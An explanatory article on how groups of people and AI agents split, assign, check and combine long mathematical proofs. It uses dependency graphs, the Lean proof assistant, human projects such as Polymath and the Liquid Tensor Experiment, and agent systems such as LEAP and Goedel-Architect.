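# Coordinating many AI agents on a shared technical argument or proof

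## Claims, dependencies and machine-checked proofs

Long proofs and technical arguments consist of smaller claims, many of which different people can prove and check separately. Mathematicians have divided their work this way for decades. In 2026 several research groups have done the same with AI agents, using from a few dozen to many thousands on a single project. An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a file editor and a proof checker, until its task ends. Most of the evidence on how such groups perform comes from mathematics, where a computer program can check the finished pieces. An engineering analysis or a safety argument has much the same structure, but human or AI readers have to check the pieces.

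### An argument as a graph

Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes, from about 300 BC, is short enough to show this structure whole. In a convenient form the theorem is that for every whole number N there is a prime at least as large as N. The proof uses N!, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to N, and the number just after it, N! + 1. The online textbook chapter *Number theory* gives a version that names each lemma it relies on. Cut along roughly those lines, the argument has four claims below the theorem:

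- Prime factors: every whole number from 2 upward has a prime factor.
- Factorials: every whole number from 1 to N divides N!.
- Neighbours: no whole number larger than 1 divides both N! and N! + 1.
- Size: every prime factor of N! + 1 is larger than N.

The size claim depends on the factorials claim and the neighbours claim. A prime factor of N! + 1 that was no larger than N would also divide N!, which contradicts the neighbours claim. The theorem depends on the prime factors claim and the size claim. Since N! + 1 is at least 2, it has a prime factor, and that factor is larger than N. For N = 5, N! is 120 and N! + 1 is 121, which equals 11 × 11, so the proof yields the prime 11.

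Such a network is a dependency graph. An arrow from one claim to another means that the proof of the second uses the first. A subclaim is a separately provable statement that a larger claim depends on; in mathematics it is usually a lemma.

On paper the same proof is a list, because sentences have to come one after another. The four claims can be written in eight orders that follow the arrows, and an author's choice among them doesn't show a group how to divide the work. The graph shows that three people could prove the prime-factor, factorials and neighbours claims at the same time without talking to each other. It also shows which claims a mistake would affect. An error in the factorials claim would leave the size claim and the theorem without a proof, though they might still be true, and would not affect the prime-factor claim. The graph must contain no loops. If one person proved the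 prime-factor claim from the theorem while another proved the theorem from the prime-factor claim, each proof might look fine, but together they would establish nothing.

At the start, prime factors, factorials and neighbours are open leaves, which are unproved claims at the edge of the graph that are ready for someone to take up. A worker can start on the size claim before these are proved. A complete proof of the size claim that assumes factorials and neighbours is called a proof sketch. Groups often write the whole plan as a blueprint, which lists a project's definitions and lemmas, their dependencies and their status. *Infinitude of Primes* is a blueprint page for this theorem, with the statement, a link to the computer-checked version and the label "complete".

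The graphs in current projects are far larger. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* describes a run by the AI company's agents in August 2026. The graph for the theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, contains 29,511 theorems, with about 533,000 smaller lemmas inside their proofs.

### Three questions about a claim

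Someone checking a claim may be asking whether the proof establishes the statement, whether the statement is true, or whether it is the statement people meant. They can easily answer one of these questions and believe they have answered another.

A flawed proof can have a true conclusion, as the history of Fermat's Last Theorem shows. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993, and Anthropic recounts that two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a critical gap. Wiles needed a year to repair it, in the end with his former student Richard Taylor. *FaithSieve* (2026), which describes a system for evaluating proofs by translating their steps into a formal language, similarly treats a machine's failure to prove a formal statement as no evidence that the statement is false, because the search for a proof can fail for engineering reasons. Showing that a statement is false requires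 a proof of its negation, for instance by counterexample.

A formal statement is faithful if it matches what the original, informal statement meant. In *Prove2Me*, a paper on a platform where many agents work on the same formal proofs, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out that an AI-written statement can lack a hypothesis or be vacuous and still have a proof that passes every mechanical check. For example, dropping the word "prime" from Euclid's theorem leaves the claim that for every N there is a number at least as large as N. This is true and has a one-line proof (choose N itself), but it is useless to anyone who wanted primes. A reader would catch this slip at once, but the same slip in a definition several levels below the theorem is much harder to notice.

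### Lean, its kernel and Mathlib

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof in its own formal language. Lean is the one that most of these projects use, and Mathlib is the main community library of mathematics in Lean. Mathlib contains Euclid's theorem, and the page LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Data.Nat.Prime.Infinite* shows it beside a translation into ordinary words. With the proof left out, it looks like this:

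```
theorem exists_infinite_primes (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ p, n ≤ p ∧ Prime p := by
  sorry
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces n, an arbitrary natural number. The second line means "there exists a p such that n is at most p and p is prime". The proof goes after `:=`, and `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Lean accepts the file with a warning, so other people can build on the theorem before anyone has proved it.

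Mathlib has a proof of a few lines there, and it follows Euclid's graph closely. It takes p to be the smallest factor of n! + 1 other than 1. Step `f1` shows that n! + 1 is not 1, and step `pp` uses `f1` to show that p is prime. Step `np` shows that n is at most p, because if p were no larger than n, it would divide n! and therefore also 1, which is impossible because p is prime by `pp` and no prime divides 1. The last line combines p, `np` and `pp`. The graph has an arrow wherever one step refers to another by name.

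People seldom write every detail of a Lean proof by hand. They use tactics, small programs that construct parts of the proof and can be complicated enough to contain bugs. Lean therefore passes the result to its kernel, the small core that decides whether to accept a proof. According to the Lean reference manual, the kernel only checks finished proofs, so a faulty tactic does not endanger Lean's soundness. The guide *What is the kernel?* says the core is kept small and separate to make it trustworthy. But the kernel is also software, and the manual's chapter on validating a Lean proof recommends a second, independent checker for high-risk cases. Even then, according to the chapter, users must still assume that the checkers don't all share a bug.

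Every formal proof also rests on axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three standard ones. Roughly, they state that equivalent propositions are equal, that one can choose an element from anything non-empty, and that related elements become equal in a quotient. Users can declare further axioms, but this is risky. In two lines of code, Lean's *Axioms* declares a falsehood as an axiom and proves 2 = 5 from it, using only valid steps.

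The placeholder `sorry` also works through an axiom, one that can prove anything. This matters for a group because finished work can depend on a missing proof without anyone noticing. The editor shows blue double check marks next to a theorem once its own proof is complete, even if a lemma it depends on contains a `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` checks all direct and indirect dependencies and reports any gap. For a finished proof, it should list no axioms beyond the three standard ones.

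### What an agent receives when Lean rejects a proof

An agent working on a Lean proof writes a candidate, runs Lean on it and reads the output before trying again. *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization* (2026) describes a simple example in which the language model GPT 5.2 runs in a loop and can call three kinds of tool. One retrieves the exact type and definition of a name in Mathlib, another gets a first translation into Lean from a specialised model, and a third runs the compiler and returns its error messages.

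Many of those messages concern the code: a mistake in syntax, a missing import, an expression of the wrong type. Others concern the mathematics. If an agent tries to prove 1 ≠ 1 with the tactic `decide`, which works out whether a simple statement is true, the message reports that the proposition is false. Usually the feedback is less final than that. Lean displays the goal that remains, beneath the facts available for proving it, as in this lightly simplified example from Lean's page on axioms:

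```
k : Nat
h : ¬k % 2 = 1
⊢ (k + 1) % 2 = 1
```

Here k is a natural number, and h is the hypothesis that k does not leave remainder 1 when divided by 2. The agent still has to prove the statement after ⊢, which is that k + 1 does leave remainder 1. It may try another tactic or extract the goal as a separate lemma, which adds a claim to the dependency graph. *AXLE* (2026), a paper on cloud tools for this kind of work, describes a single attempt as taking up to dozens of turns, in which the agent extracts unfinished goals as lemmas, attempts those in the same way, repairs local failures and merges the fragments.

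Some systems divide even this loop among several agents. In *MerLean-Prover* (2026), a planning agent can edit only the proof plan, a Lean agent can edit only the Lean code, and a checking agent cannot edit anything and answers a single true-or-false question. The system works through the statements in the plan in dependency order. After each attempt, it marks the statement as closed, tries it again or sends the plan back for revision.

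### Discovering a proof and formalizing a known one

Formalization means rewriting a statement or proof in the language of a proof assistant, while discovery means finding a new argument. Many of the largest results of 2026 are formalizations, including that of Fermat's Last Theorem in August. Dozens of agents running Anthropic's model Claude produced 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, more than five times the size of Mathlib, and humans wrote only the one-line statement of the goal in Lean. The proof followed a later exposition of Wiles and Taylor's mathematics, and Anthropic describes the verification as the new part.

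This affects what we can learn about coordination from the run. With a known proof, the upper part of the dependency graph exists before the agents begin, and experts have already accepted its main claims. A group looking for a new proof starts without that graph and may spend most of its effort on a subclaim that is false or leads nowhere. Formalizing a known proof still takes much more than transcribing it. Wiles's 129 pages omit steps that experts find obvious and cite a large literature, most of which nobody had yet formalized in Lean. The agents had to write thousands of intermediate statements, and some were false. Other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone worked on its proof, and Anthropic reports that they caught several false ones early.

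The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of primes, concerns the zeros of the zeta function. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had raised the proven lower bound on the fraction of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Two of the company's mathematicians validated the paper, two outside experts examined it, and Claude also supplied a formal proof. Anthropic's researchers say that Claude often formalizes parts of a new proof while it is still working on the rest, apparently to check its own hypotheses.

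In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, made the much larger claim that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis itself. He released 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper. In Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said that a proof that passes the computer's check would very likely satisfy him, but that he did not yet understand this one. Hours after the announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026), citing Scientific American, reports that number theorists also had to confirm that the theorem at the end of the code really is Riemann's hypothesis. Lean's kernel cannot check whether a formal statement is faithful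 to the original.

### Split, assign, check, join

Any group of people or agents that builds a long argument together must split it into subclaims, assign them to workers, check the results and combine them into a proof of the original claim.

All four appear in a second formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Anthropic ran with 1,000 agents in 28.7 hours, according to the Russian-language report *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026). Anthropic supplied 60 statements (the theorem and 59 intermediate results) and 47 lemmas from the earlier run. One agent, the orchestrator, assigned tasks to the others. It first gave the statements to groups of 16 or 17 helpers, and the agents split the harder statements further. The hardest, the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, became a tree of 2,418 subtasks up to ten levels deep,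 with about 750 helpers working on it. A result counted only once Lean had accepted it. Each helper worked on a separate branch of the code and sent finished changes to the common main branch. Many projects hold such changes in a merge queue, where they wait to be checked before entering the shared repository. The helpers finished Langlands–Tunnell in hour 28.4, and Lean confirmed the proof of the whole theorem 18 minutes later.

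## How groups of people have built long proofs

The classification of finite simple groups is probably the largest proof that mathematicians have built without a proof assistant. Groups describe symmetry, and simple groups are the basic components of all finite groups, much as primes are the basic components of whole numbers. The theorem is that every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. About a hundred mathematicians contributed to the proof, in several hundred papers. Most of these appeared between 1955 and 1983 (Solomon, *On Finite Simple Groups and Their Classification*, 1995).

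The mathematicians who classified the finite simple groups divided the work by cases, showing for each kind of simple group that it had to be on the list of known ones. In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein of Rutgers University set out a 16-step programme for the remaining cases, and specialists took these up largely by informal agreement. The record of their results consisted of journal articles, unpublished manuscripts and the memories of the leading people in the field.

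When Gorenstein announced the full theorem in 1983, one case had been counted as proved but was still open. That case, the quasithin groups, which are small by a certain technical measure, rested on a manuscript of about 800 pages that Geoffrey Mason had neither finished nor published. *A Dumb Group Theory Question* (2018) dates the repair to 2004, when Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith published a proof of about 1,200 pages in two volumes. *The Classification* reports that their proof turned up no new groups. The theorem had therefore been true all along, but other mathematicians had used it for two decades before its proof was complete.

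A wrong proof in one of the other cases would be harder to notice. Solomon recounts that mathematicians often predicted a sporadic group years before anyone confirmed that it existed. They predicted the largest, the Monster, in 1973 but didn't construct it until 1980. *The Classification* includes one mathematician's worry about somebody mistakenly "disproving" the existence of a group they didn't expect to find. A revision project that began in the 1980s is rewriting the proof as a connected series of books, which should make such a mistake easier to find.

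### Polymath and its long threads

In January 2009 Timothy Gowers, a mathematician at Cambridge, asked on his blog whether massively collaborative mathematics was possible and invited readers to try it in the comments. He chose the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which *Toward a Comparative Cognitive History* (2012) explains in terms of tic-tac-toe in many dimensions. Roughly, if the dimension is high enough, nobody can fill a fixed share of the cells without completing a line. Mathematicians already had a proof, but it used advanced techniques from another field, and Gowers wanted an elementary one.

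The project had no assigned tasks. Its rules discouraged people from working on their own for long without reporting back. *Mathematical practice, crowdsourcing, and social machines* (2013) quotes two other rules, that a thought could be tentative or even incorrect and that an ideal comment was a "quantum of progress". Other readers checked comments by replying to them. Gowers announced success after about six weeks. Writing up the proof took closer to six months, according to *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (2014), a retrospective by participants in a later project under the collective pseudonym D.H.J. Polymath. It took that long partly because the argument was scattered across hundreds of comments, according to Scientific American's *Project Polymath*.

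Anyone could take part in Polymath 1, but a few people did most of the work. *An analysis of polymath 1* counts 133 contributors over 112 days, while Scientific American attributes the main work to six, all professional mathematicians, and calls this a bit of a disappointment. In *The polymath project*, Cranshaw and Kittur (2011) analysed the discussion and found that leadership mattered and that a small share of the participants wrote most of the content. They also found that almost everyone had contributed something influential, so counting comments undervalues occasional participants.

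The imbalance seems to grow with the difficulty of the problem. In *Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems*, Kloumann, Tan and colleagues compared the Polymath projects with "mini-polymaths", which used the same format for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Activity was concentrated among fewer people on the research problems. They also tested whether algorithms and graduate students in applied mathematics could recognise important comments from the text. The task was difficult for both, though the best algorithms beat the baseline and did about as well as the students. A moderator trying to filter out unimportant comments for newcomers would have had the same difficulty.

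Newcomers to the first Polymath project had a lot to read, because its thread grew to more than 1,270 comments, most of them well over 100 words long. The blog post *Update on the polymath project* contrasts this with an online chess match between Garry Kasparov and a "World Team" of volunteers. People could join the match late because only the current position mattered, and because the player Irina Krush kept a public tree of the analysis so far. A half-finished proof has no equivalent of the current position, so Polymath's host opened a new post from time to time with a summary of the progress, and a wiki held the longer arguments and links.

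### Lowering the gap between primes

Polymath 8 had a more definite division of labour. In May 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of consecutive primes are at most 70 million apart. The twin prime conjecture says that 70 million can be replaced by 2. Zhang had not tried to find the smallest number his method allowed, so other people worked on lowering it. Their improvements first appeared in scattered remarks and blog comments, and the effort became a Polymath project in June.

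| Date | Proven bound | Where the improvement came from |
|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | 70,000,000 | Zhang's paper |
| Late May 2013 | 59,470,640 | Small changes to the paper's first steps, some by computer |
| Early June 2013 | about 280,000 | A better sieve and tighter constants |
| End of June 2013 | below 7,000 | Improvements to every part |
| Later in 2013 | 4,680 | Final result of the first phase |
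| Autumn 2013 | 600 | James Maynard's separate method |
| May 2014 | 246 | Second phase, with Maynard |

The argument split well because its parts passed only a little information to each other. It ends with a pattern of k whole numbers, such as 0, 2, 6. The pattern must not rule out primes for a trivial reason. For example, 0, 2, 4 fails because adding the same whole number to all three always produces a multiple of 3. Zhang's method shows that if k is large enough, infinitely many shifted copies of such a pattern contain at least two primes, so the width of the pattern bounds the gap between those primes. Zhang needed k to be 3,500,000, and the project reduced it to 632, for which a pattern of width 4,680 exists.

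Five loosely connected groups formed. Two worked on different estimates of how evenly the primes are spread, and a third combined these into one. The fourth, the sieve group, turned that estimate into a value of k, and the fifth searched for the narrowest pattern with k entries. In Polymath's retrospective, Terence Tao of UCLA, who led the project, calls this a factory production line. An advance at the start could lower the final bound almost immediately, and for several weeks new values came daily. By the end of June, short programs and a public database of patterns did much of the conversion automatically.

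This meant that people could contribute without understanding number theory as a whole. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who specialized in another area, joined because the search for narrow patterns was essentially a self-contained problem. Wouter Castryck, who worked on the same search, later wrote that he had not understood every detail of the paper, which he found somewhat uncomfortable as a coauthor. The first version was 163 pages long, and no one had needed to understand all of it during the research.

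The project had only a dozen or two active participants, and the reliability of its result depended heavily on a few of them. Gergely Harcos, who read the posts line by line and acted as an early referee, recalls posting several "proofs" of an inequality that turned out to be false. When the paper was ready, Emmanuel Kowalski of ETH Zurich checked every line and recomputed every numerical constant. He found one minor mistake, and the journal's referees found a few more. Kowalski thought this was an exceptionally small number of errors. He doubted that a similar paper would come out so well if its authors worked more independently and without leadership as strong as Tao's.

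Good organisation also did not guarantee that people were working on the right subclaims. Maynard had stayed out of the project to avoid competing with it. His method got the bound down to 600 without the new estimates of how the primes are spread, which had been the most difficult part of both Zhang's proof and Polymath's. For the purpose of bounding the gap, three of the five groups (the two that worked on these estimates and the one that combined them) had been improving something that was no longer necessary. (The estimates remained useful for related questions.)

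### Blueprints for formal proofs

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid used to stack oranges. His proof, part of it joint work with Samuel Ferguson, combined about 300 pages of text with large computer calculations. Twelve referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the calculations. Hales responded in 2003 by starting Flyspeck, a project to produce a formal proof that a computer could check. The project finished in August 2014, and the paper describing it has 22 authors.

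For Flyspeck, Hales rewrote the mathematics as a book, *Dense Sphere Packings: A Blueprint for Formal Proofs* (2012), which spelled out the definitions and lemmas for the people who would formalize them. He did this because journal proofs leave out steps that experts can supply, and someone formalizing a single lemma may not be an expert. Many of the people formalizing the proof worked in Vietnam, while Hales was at the University of Pittsburgh. He also put bounties on some pieces, and Brown, Kaliszyk and Urban have since tried bounties with AI agents in *Agent Hunt*.

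Most of the proof was in a proof assistant called HOL Light, but a long enumeration of graphs was in another, Isabelle. The HOL Light proof assumes the result of the enumeration. Neither program could check that this assumption matched the statement proved in Isabelle, so the people who joined the two parts had to check it themselves.

The Liquid Tensor Experiment began in December 2020, when Peter Scholze asked the formalization community to check a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. The theorem is part of condensed mathematics, which the two were developing as a new foundation for parts of analysis. Scholze considered the theorem extremely important, but he had doubts about the proof and was not sure that anyone else had gone through its details. A group led by Johan Commelin used Lean to check the part that worried him most by the end of May 2021 and finished the whole theorem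 in July 2022.

Their blueprint was a web document made with software by Patrick Massot. The software links each definition and lemma, written in ordinary mathematical language, to its Lean version, and colours a dependency graph to show what is finished. A volunteer who knew little about condensed mathematics could pick a lemma with its prerequisites already stated, and the rest of the group did not have to check the proof because Lean did. When the blueprint was unclear or an argument didn't work as written, the group could ask Scholze. He came to understand better why his own proof worked, because the formalizers had to spell out steps he had treated as routine.

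### Twenty-two million implications

Flyspeck and the Liquid Tensor Experiment both started from an existing proof. The Equational Theories Project, which Tao launched in September 2024, used Lean to organise research on questions whose answers were mostly unknown. These questions were about equational laws on magmas. A magma is a set with an operation ◇ that combines any two elements into one, and an equational law is a rule such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x. The project aimed to determine, for each ordered pair of different laws among the 4,694 simplest, whether the first implies the second, which gave 4,694 × 4,693, or 22,028,942, questions.

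For example, the game of rock-paper-scissors shows that the commutative law does not imply the associative law. Take the elements rock, paper and scissors, and let x ◇ y be the winner when x meets y, with x ◇ x = x. The operation is commutative because the order of the players makes no difference. It is not associative, because (rock ◇ paper) ◇ scissors is scissors while rock ◇ (paper ◇ scissors) is rock. The same example disproves any other implication between two laws when the operation satisfies the first law and violates the second.

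Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) report in *The Equational Theories Project* that 524 such tables together refuted about 13.6 million of the 13.9 million false implications. They found these tables by searching all magmas with up to four elements, which took 165 hours of processor time. For the true implications, they relied mainly on automated theorem provers, programs that search for a proof without human guidance. Only 10,657 of the roughly 8.2 million true implications needed a direct proof, since the rest followed by chaining these together or by reversing the order of the operation.

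People had to handle the cases that the programs couldn't settle. Perhaps two dozen false implications each required an elaborate construction, and the hardest took several contributors several months and just over 4,000 lines of Lean. Language models played a small part. They helped write graphical interfaces and complete bits of code, and ChatGPT once guessed a system of rewriting rules that settled every implication from one law. On most of the difficult cases, they suggested nothing that the participants couldn't already propose. These were models from 2024 and early 2025, so their performance is weak evidence about the agents of 2026.

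The project met its main goal on 14 April 2025. When the paper appeared, one implication and its mirror image were still unresolved in a second version of the question, restricted to finite magmas.

More than fifty people contributed, many of them strangers to one another, and seven of the paper's 34 authors list no affiliation. Bolan and colleagues point out that moderators reviewed and combined the contributions in Polymath, but could not have done so for over twenty million statements. Here, contributors claimed tasks on the code-sharing site GitHub, where a script made sure that nobody else had claimed the same task. In an earlier project, Tao had kept the list of claims by hand. After a contributor submitted a proof, automated checks compiled it and ran additional proof checkers. If it also passed a human review, it entered the main repository. Many of the proposed informal proofs contained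 real errors, but seeming trustworthy wasn't enough to get a faulty proof into the repository.

The participants used the blueprint differently than it had been used for Scholze's theorem. Nobody knew the proofs, so they could not draw the dependency graph in advance. They tracked progress with a dashboard of open implications and wrote blueprint chapters as they found new methods. For an individual hard case, they developed the blueprint and the Lean proof together through several drafts.

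### What still needed experts

Lean checked the proofs, but the organisers still had to review the basic definitions and theorem statements themselves, because Lean would accept a valid proof of a badly worded statement. They also had to keep contributors from using tactics that bypass Lean's kernel. The scripts around Lean were not formally verified, and Bolan and colleagues mention that a simple indexing error in one of them could lead people to work on thousands of meaningless conjectures. The final count of implications also depends on such programs, because Lean checked the directly proved results and software outside Lean extended them to the remaining pairs.

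Maintainers created the tasks, helped people who were stuck and decided how to organise the code. They compare the job to that of a principal investigator in a large experiment, because it requires enough mathematics to understand the whole project and enough engineering to repair the tools. The project had too few maintainers at the start. By the time they noticed that Mathlib already contained a theory of free magmas, contributors had written their own and built on it, and replacing it no longer seemed worth the effort.

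## Splitting a theorem into subclaims

The organisers of the Equational Theories Project could hand out tasks freely because each implication was a self-contained question. Most theorems don't come already divided this way, so someone has to find statements that are easier to prove than the theorem and that together imply it. A split is valid if it comes with a proof sketch of the parent claim that assumes the subclaims and nothing else unproved. Lean can check this sketch before anyone has proved any of the subclaims. In *Turing Agent* (2026), a split takes effect only after Lean has verified that the subclaims imply the parent. Several agents can then try to prove independent subclaims at the same time.

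A sketch establishes that the parent holds if all the subclaims hold, but it is not evidence that they do. Rewording a lemma after another agent has used it in a sketch could break the sketch, so nobody can edit a statement or an accepted sketch on Prove2Me, the shared platform that Chen and colleagues built. When agents have proved every lemma that a sketch relies on, the platform automatically marks the parent as proved.

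### Huang's proof in four lemmas

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with Hao Huang's 2019 proof of the Sensitivity Conjecture. Huang settled this computer science question by proving a theorem about the n-dimensional cube, whose corners are the 2ⁿ strings of n zeros and ones. Two corners are neighbours if their strings differ in exactly one place. The strings with an even number of ones make up half of the corners, and no two of them are neighbours. Huang proved that any set containing more than half of the corners has a corner with at least √n neighbours in the set. For n = 9, any 257 of the 512 corners include one with at least three neighbours among the 257.

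The proof uses a matrix, a square table of numbers, with one row and one column for each corner of the cube. Huang builds it step by step from smaller ones, where I is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

```
A₁ = | 0  1 |        Aₙ = | Aₙ₋₁    I   |
     | 1  0 |             |  I    −Aₙ₋₁ |
```

An eigenvalue of a matrix is a number by which the matrix stretches some vector without turning it off its line. The sketch on Prove2Me derives the theorem from four lemmas:

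- Spectrum: half of the 2ⁿ eigenvalues of Aₙ are √n, and the other half are −√n.
- Signs: Aₙ has 1 or −1 wherever two corners are neighbours, and 0 everywhere else.
- Interlacing: if one deletes k rows and the matching k columns from a symmetric matrix, the largest eigenvalue of what remains is at least the (k+1)th largest eigenvalue of the original. (This is the part of Cauchy's interlace theorem that the proof needs.)
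- Degree: take any network of points and a symmetric matrix of zeros, ones and minus ones that is 0 wherever two points are not neighbours. Some point has at least as many neighbours as the matrix's largest eigenvalue.

The proof of the theorem takes a set of 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 corners and deletes the rows and columns of the other 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 from Aₙ. By interlacing, the largest eigenvalue of the remaining matrix is at least the 2ⁿ⁻¹th largest eigenvalue of Aₙ, which is √n by the spectrum lemma. The remaining matrix fits the network of chosen corners by the signs lemma, so the degree lemma gives a corner with at least √n neighbours in the set. With one corner fewer, interlacing would only give a lower bound of −√n, which is too weak for the argument to work.

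Someone can prove each lemma without seeing the others. Interlacing is a textbook theorem about all symmetric matrices, and the spectrum lemma is a matrix calculation, so neither requires knowing what a cube is. To prove the spectrum lemma, one multiplies Aₙ by itself and shows by induction that the result is n times I, so every eigenvalue is √n or −√n. The diagonal of Aₙ contains only zeros, so the eigenvalues add up to 0, which means √n and −√n occur equally often.

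The proof of the degree lemma is about equally short. Take a vector that the matrix multiplies by its largest eigenvalue, and look at the point where the vector's entry is largest in absolute value. The matrix multiplies this entry by the eigenvalue, and the result is also the sum of the neighbours' entries, with some signs changed. None of those entries is larger in absolute value, so the number of neighbours must be at least the eigenvalue. An agent on Prove2Me can submit this proof without downloading or compiling the main theorem.

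Whoever splits the theorem still has to know how the pieces will fit together. For example, the Lean version of the degree lemma uses an arbitrary neighbour relation instead of Mathlib's graph type, so it applies directly to a subset of the cube's corners. An agent that had seen only the informal lemma might well have chosen Mathlib's type, and someone would have had to convert the result later.

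### False subclaims and disproofs

A split can pass Lean's check and still be useless, most obviously when a subclaim is false. Suppose the prime-factor claim in the split for Euclid's theorem omitted the words "from 2 upward". It would then be false, because 1 has no prime factor. Lean would still accept the sketch, but nobody could complete the proof.

Similarly, during work on the Sensitivity Conjecture, one agent proposed a sketch that relied on a lemma called `gotsman_linial`, which a second agent disproved. The first agent then added a missing boundary condition, and the corrected lemma, `gotsman_linial_with_zero`, completed that branch of the proof.

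Without the disproof, the other agents could not have told the false lemma from a true one that was hard to prove, and they could have spent any amount of effort on it. Lean can check a disproof like any other proof, so nobody has to decide which of two disagreeing agents to believe. A disproof often contains a counterexample too, which helps in repairing the statement. In the Euclid example, the counterexample 1 makes the missing condition almost obvious.

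Looking for disproofs also takes effort. *LEVER* (Jain, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a method for finding proofs at low cost, lets an agent abandon a subclaim by reporting it as false with an informal reason. It leaves out formal disproofs because the attempts can turn into long searches. This avoids those searches, but an agent can then give up on a true subclaim because of a bad argument.

### Subclaims of the wrong size

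Davis (2025), in *Gödel's Poetry*, an open-source system that splits theorems recursively, gives an example in which the language model GPT-5 splits the infinitude of primes into five subclaims. In words, they are:

1. For every n, there is a number equal to the product of all primes up to n.
2. For every n, there is a number equal to the product of all primes up to n.
3. That product plus 1 has a prime divisor.
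4. Any such prime divisor is larger than n.
5. For every n, there is a prime larger than n.

The fifth subclaim is the theorem itself, and the sketch proves the theorem by citing that subclaim, without using the other four. This is a valid split by the definition above, and Lean accepts it because every statement implies itself, but an agent assigned to the fifth subclaim has the same problem that the system started with. Davis instructs the model to write lemmas that are simpler than the original theorem but not trivial. This split meets neither requirement, because the fifth subclaim is no simpler than the theorem and the first two are trivial, as well as identical to each other.

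Agents use up their attempts on a subclaim that is too large and then have to split it anyway. If it is too small, they put more work into stating it and fitting it into the larger proof than into the mathematics. Jain and colleagues found that the model they used tended to split even simple problems, so they required a direct proof of any goal that looked like it would take little work, and of every goal five levels below the theorem. Davis allows 20 levels. Beyond that, the system returns to an earlier claim, at least two levels up, and splits it differently.

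A missing definition causes trouble even when all the lemmas are true and of a sensible size. The sketch of Huang's theorem takes its definition of the cube from a shared file. Without such a file, one agent might treat the corners as strings of bits and another as the numbers from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. Both could prove correct lemmas, but the lemmas could not be combined until somebody proved the two descriptions equivalent. Definitions therefore have to come before the lemmas that mention them, and it helps if a split lists them explicitly.

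### LEAP: try, split, store, repeat

Two papers from June 2026 describe quite different ways for agents to find a good split. Kung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, use recursive splitting. Their system relies on a general-purpose language model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no special training for Lean. It treats every goal, starting with the theorem, as follows:

1. It reads the goal's statement from the graph, along with its dependencies and any related lemmas.
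2. It tries to prove the goal directly. The model writes an informal proof, translates it into Lean and revises it in response to error messages.
3. If this fails, the model writes an informal plan that uses new lemmas and turns the plan into a proof sketch. Only the new lemmas may contain `sorry`.
4. Once Lean has accepted the sketch, the model reviews the split. It judges whether the lemmas are relevant, easier than the goal and likely to lead to a full proof.
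5. If the split passes and creates no loop, the system adds it to the graph and applies the same steps to each new lemma.

The system works down one branch at a time. If a branch looks unpromising, it backtracks and tries another split.

Unlike an ordinary dependency graph, this graph has to record alternative ways to split a goal. It is called an AND-OR graph because a goal needs only one of its splits to succeed, while a split needs all of its lemmas. For the infinitude of primes, one split might follow Euclid and another might use Fermat numbers, such as 5, 17 and 257, no two of which share a prime factor. Both splits need the prime-factor claim, and LEAP stores a shared lemma like this once and reuses it. The model can also propose lemmas that the current sketch doesn't need but that may be useful later.

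To test whether this sharing helps, Kung and colleagues ran a version that kept each branch separate. On Lean-IMO-Bench, a set of 60 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, this version solved 22 of the 30 basic problems and 12 of the 30 advanced ones. The version with the shared graph solved 25 and 17. A difference of eight problems is too small to measure the benefit precisely, but five of the eight came from the advanced set, where proofs are longer and agents have more lemmas to share.

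Most of the improvement over the model alone came from splitting and revision. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 20.0% of the basic problems and 3.3% of the advanced ones when given 128 independent attempts at each problem and no feedback from Lean. LEAP has also handled longer arguments. It wrote more than 5,000 lines of Lean for part of a problem posed by Donald Knuth, following an informal argument of about 20 pages.

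### Goedel-Architect: draw the whole plan, then revise it

*Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai et al., 2026) starts with a blueprint of the entire proof. A language model receives the formal statement of the theorem, sometimes with an informal proof, and writes a single Lean file of definitions and lemmas. Each lemma lists the other entries that its proof may use. The model corrects the file until Lean can read every statement and the lists contain no circular dependencies. At this stage, neither the theorem nor any lemma has been proved from the entries on its list.

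The system then sends all the lemmas to separate provers at the same time. A prover is a language model with access to Lean and a search tool for Mathlib. It receives its own lemma and the entries the lemma may use, but not the rest of the graph. It can return a proof or, if it finds a counterexample, a formal disproof. If it finds neither, it returns a diagnosis. The prover uses the label `STATEMENT_WRONG` when the lemma appears false as written, and `PROOF_TOO_HARD` when the lemma appears true but the prover could not prove it from the facts it had.

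After each round, a model reads these results and rewrites the graph. It might insert helper lemmas below a hard one, let a lemma's proof use another fact, or correct or remove a false statement. Proved lemmas stay in the graph, but a change to something they depend on can reopen them. The provers then try the revised blueprint, and this repeats until every lemma is proved or the system reaches its revision limit.

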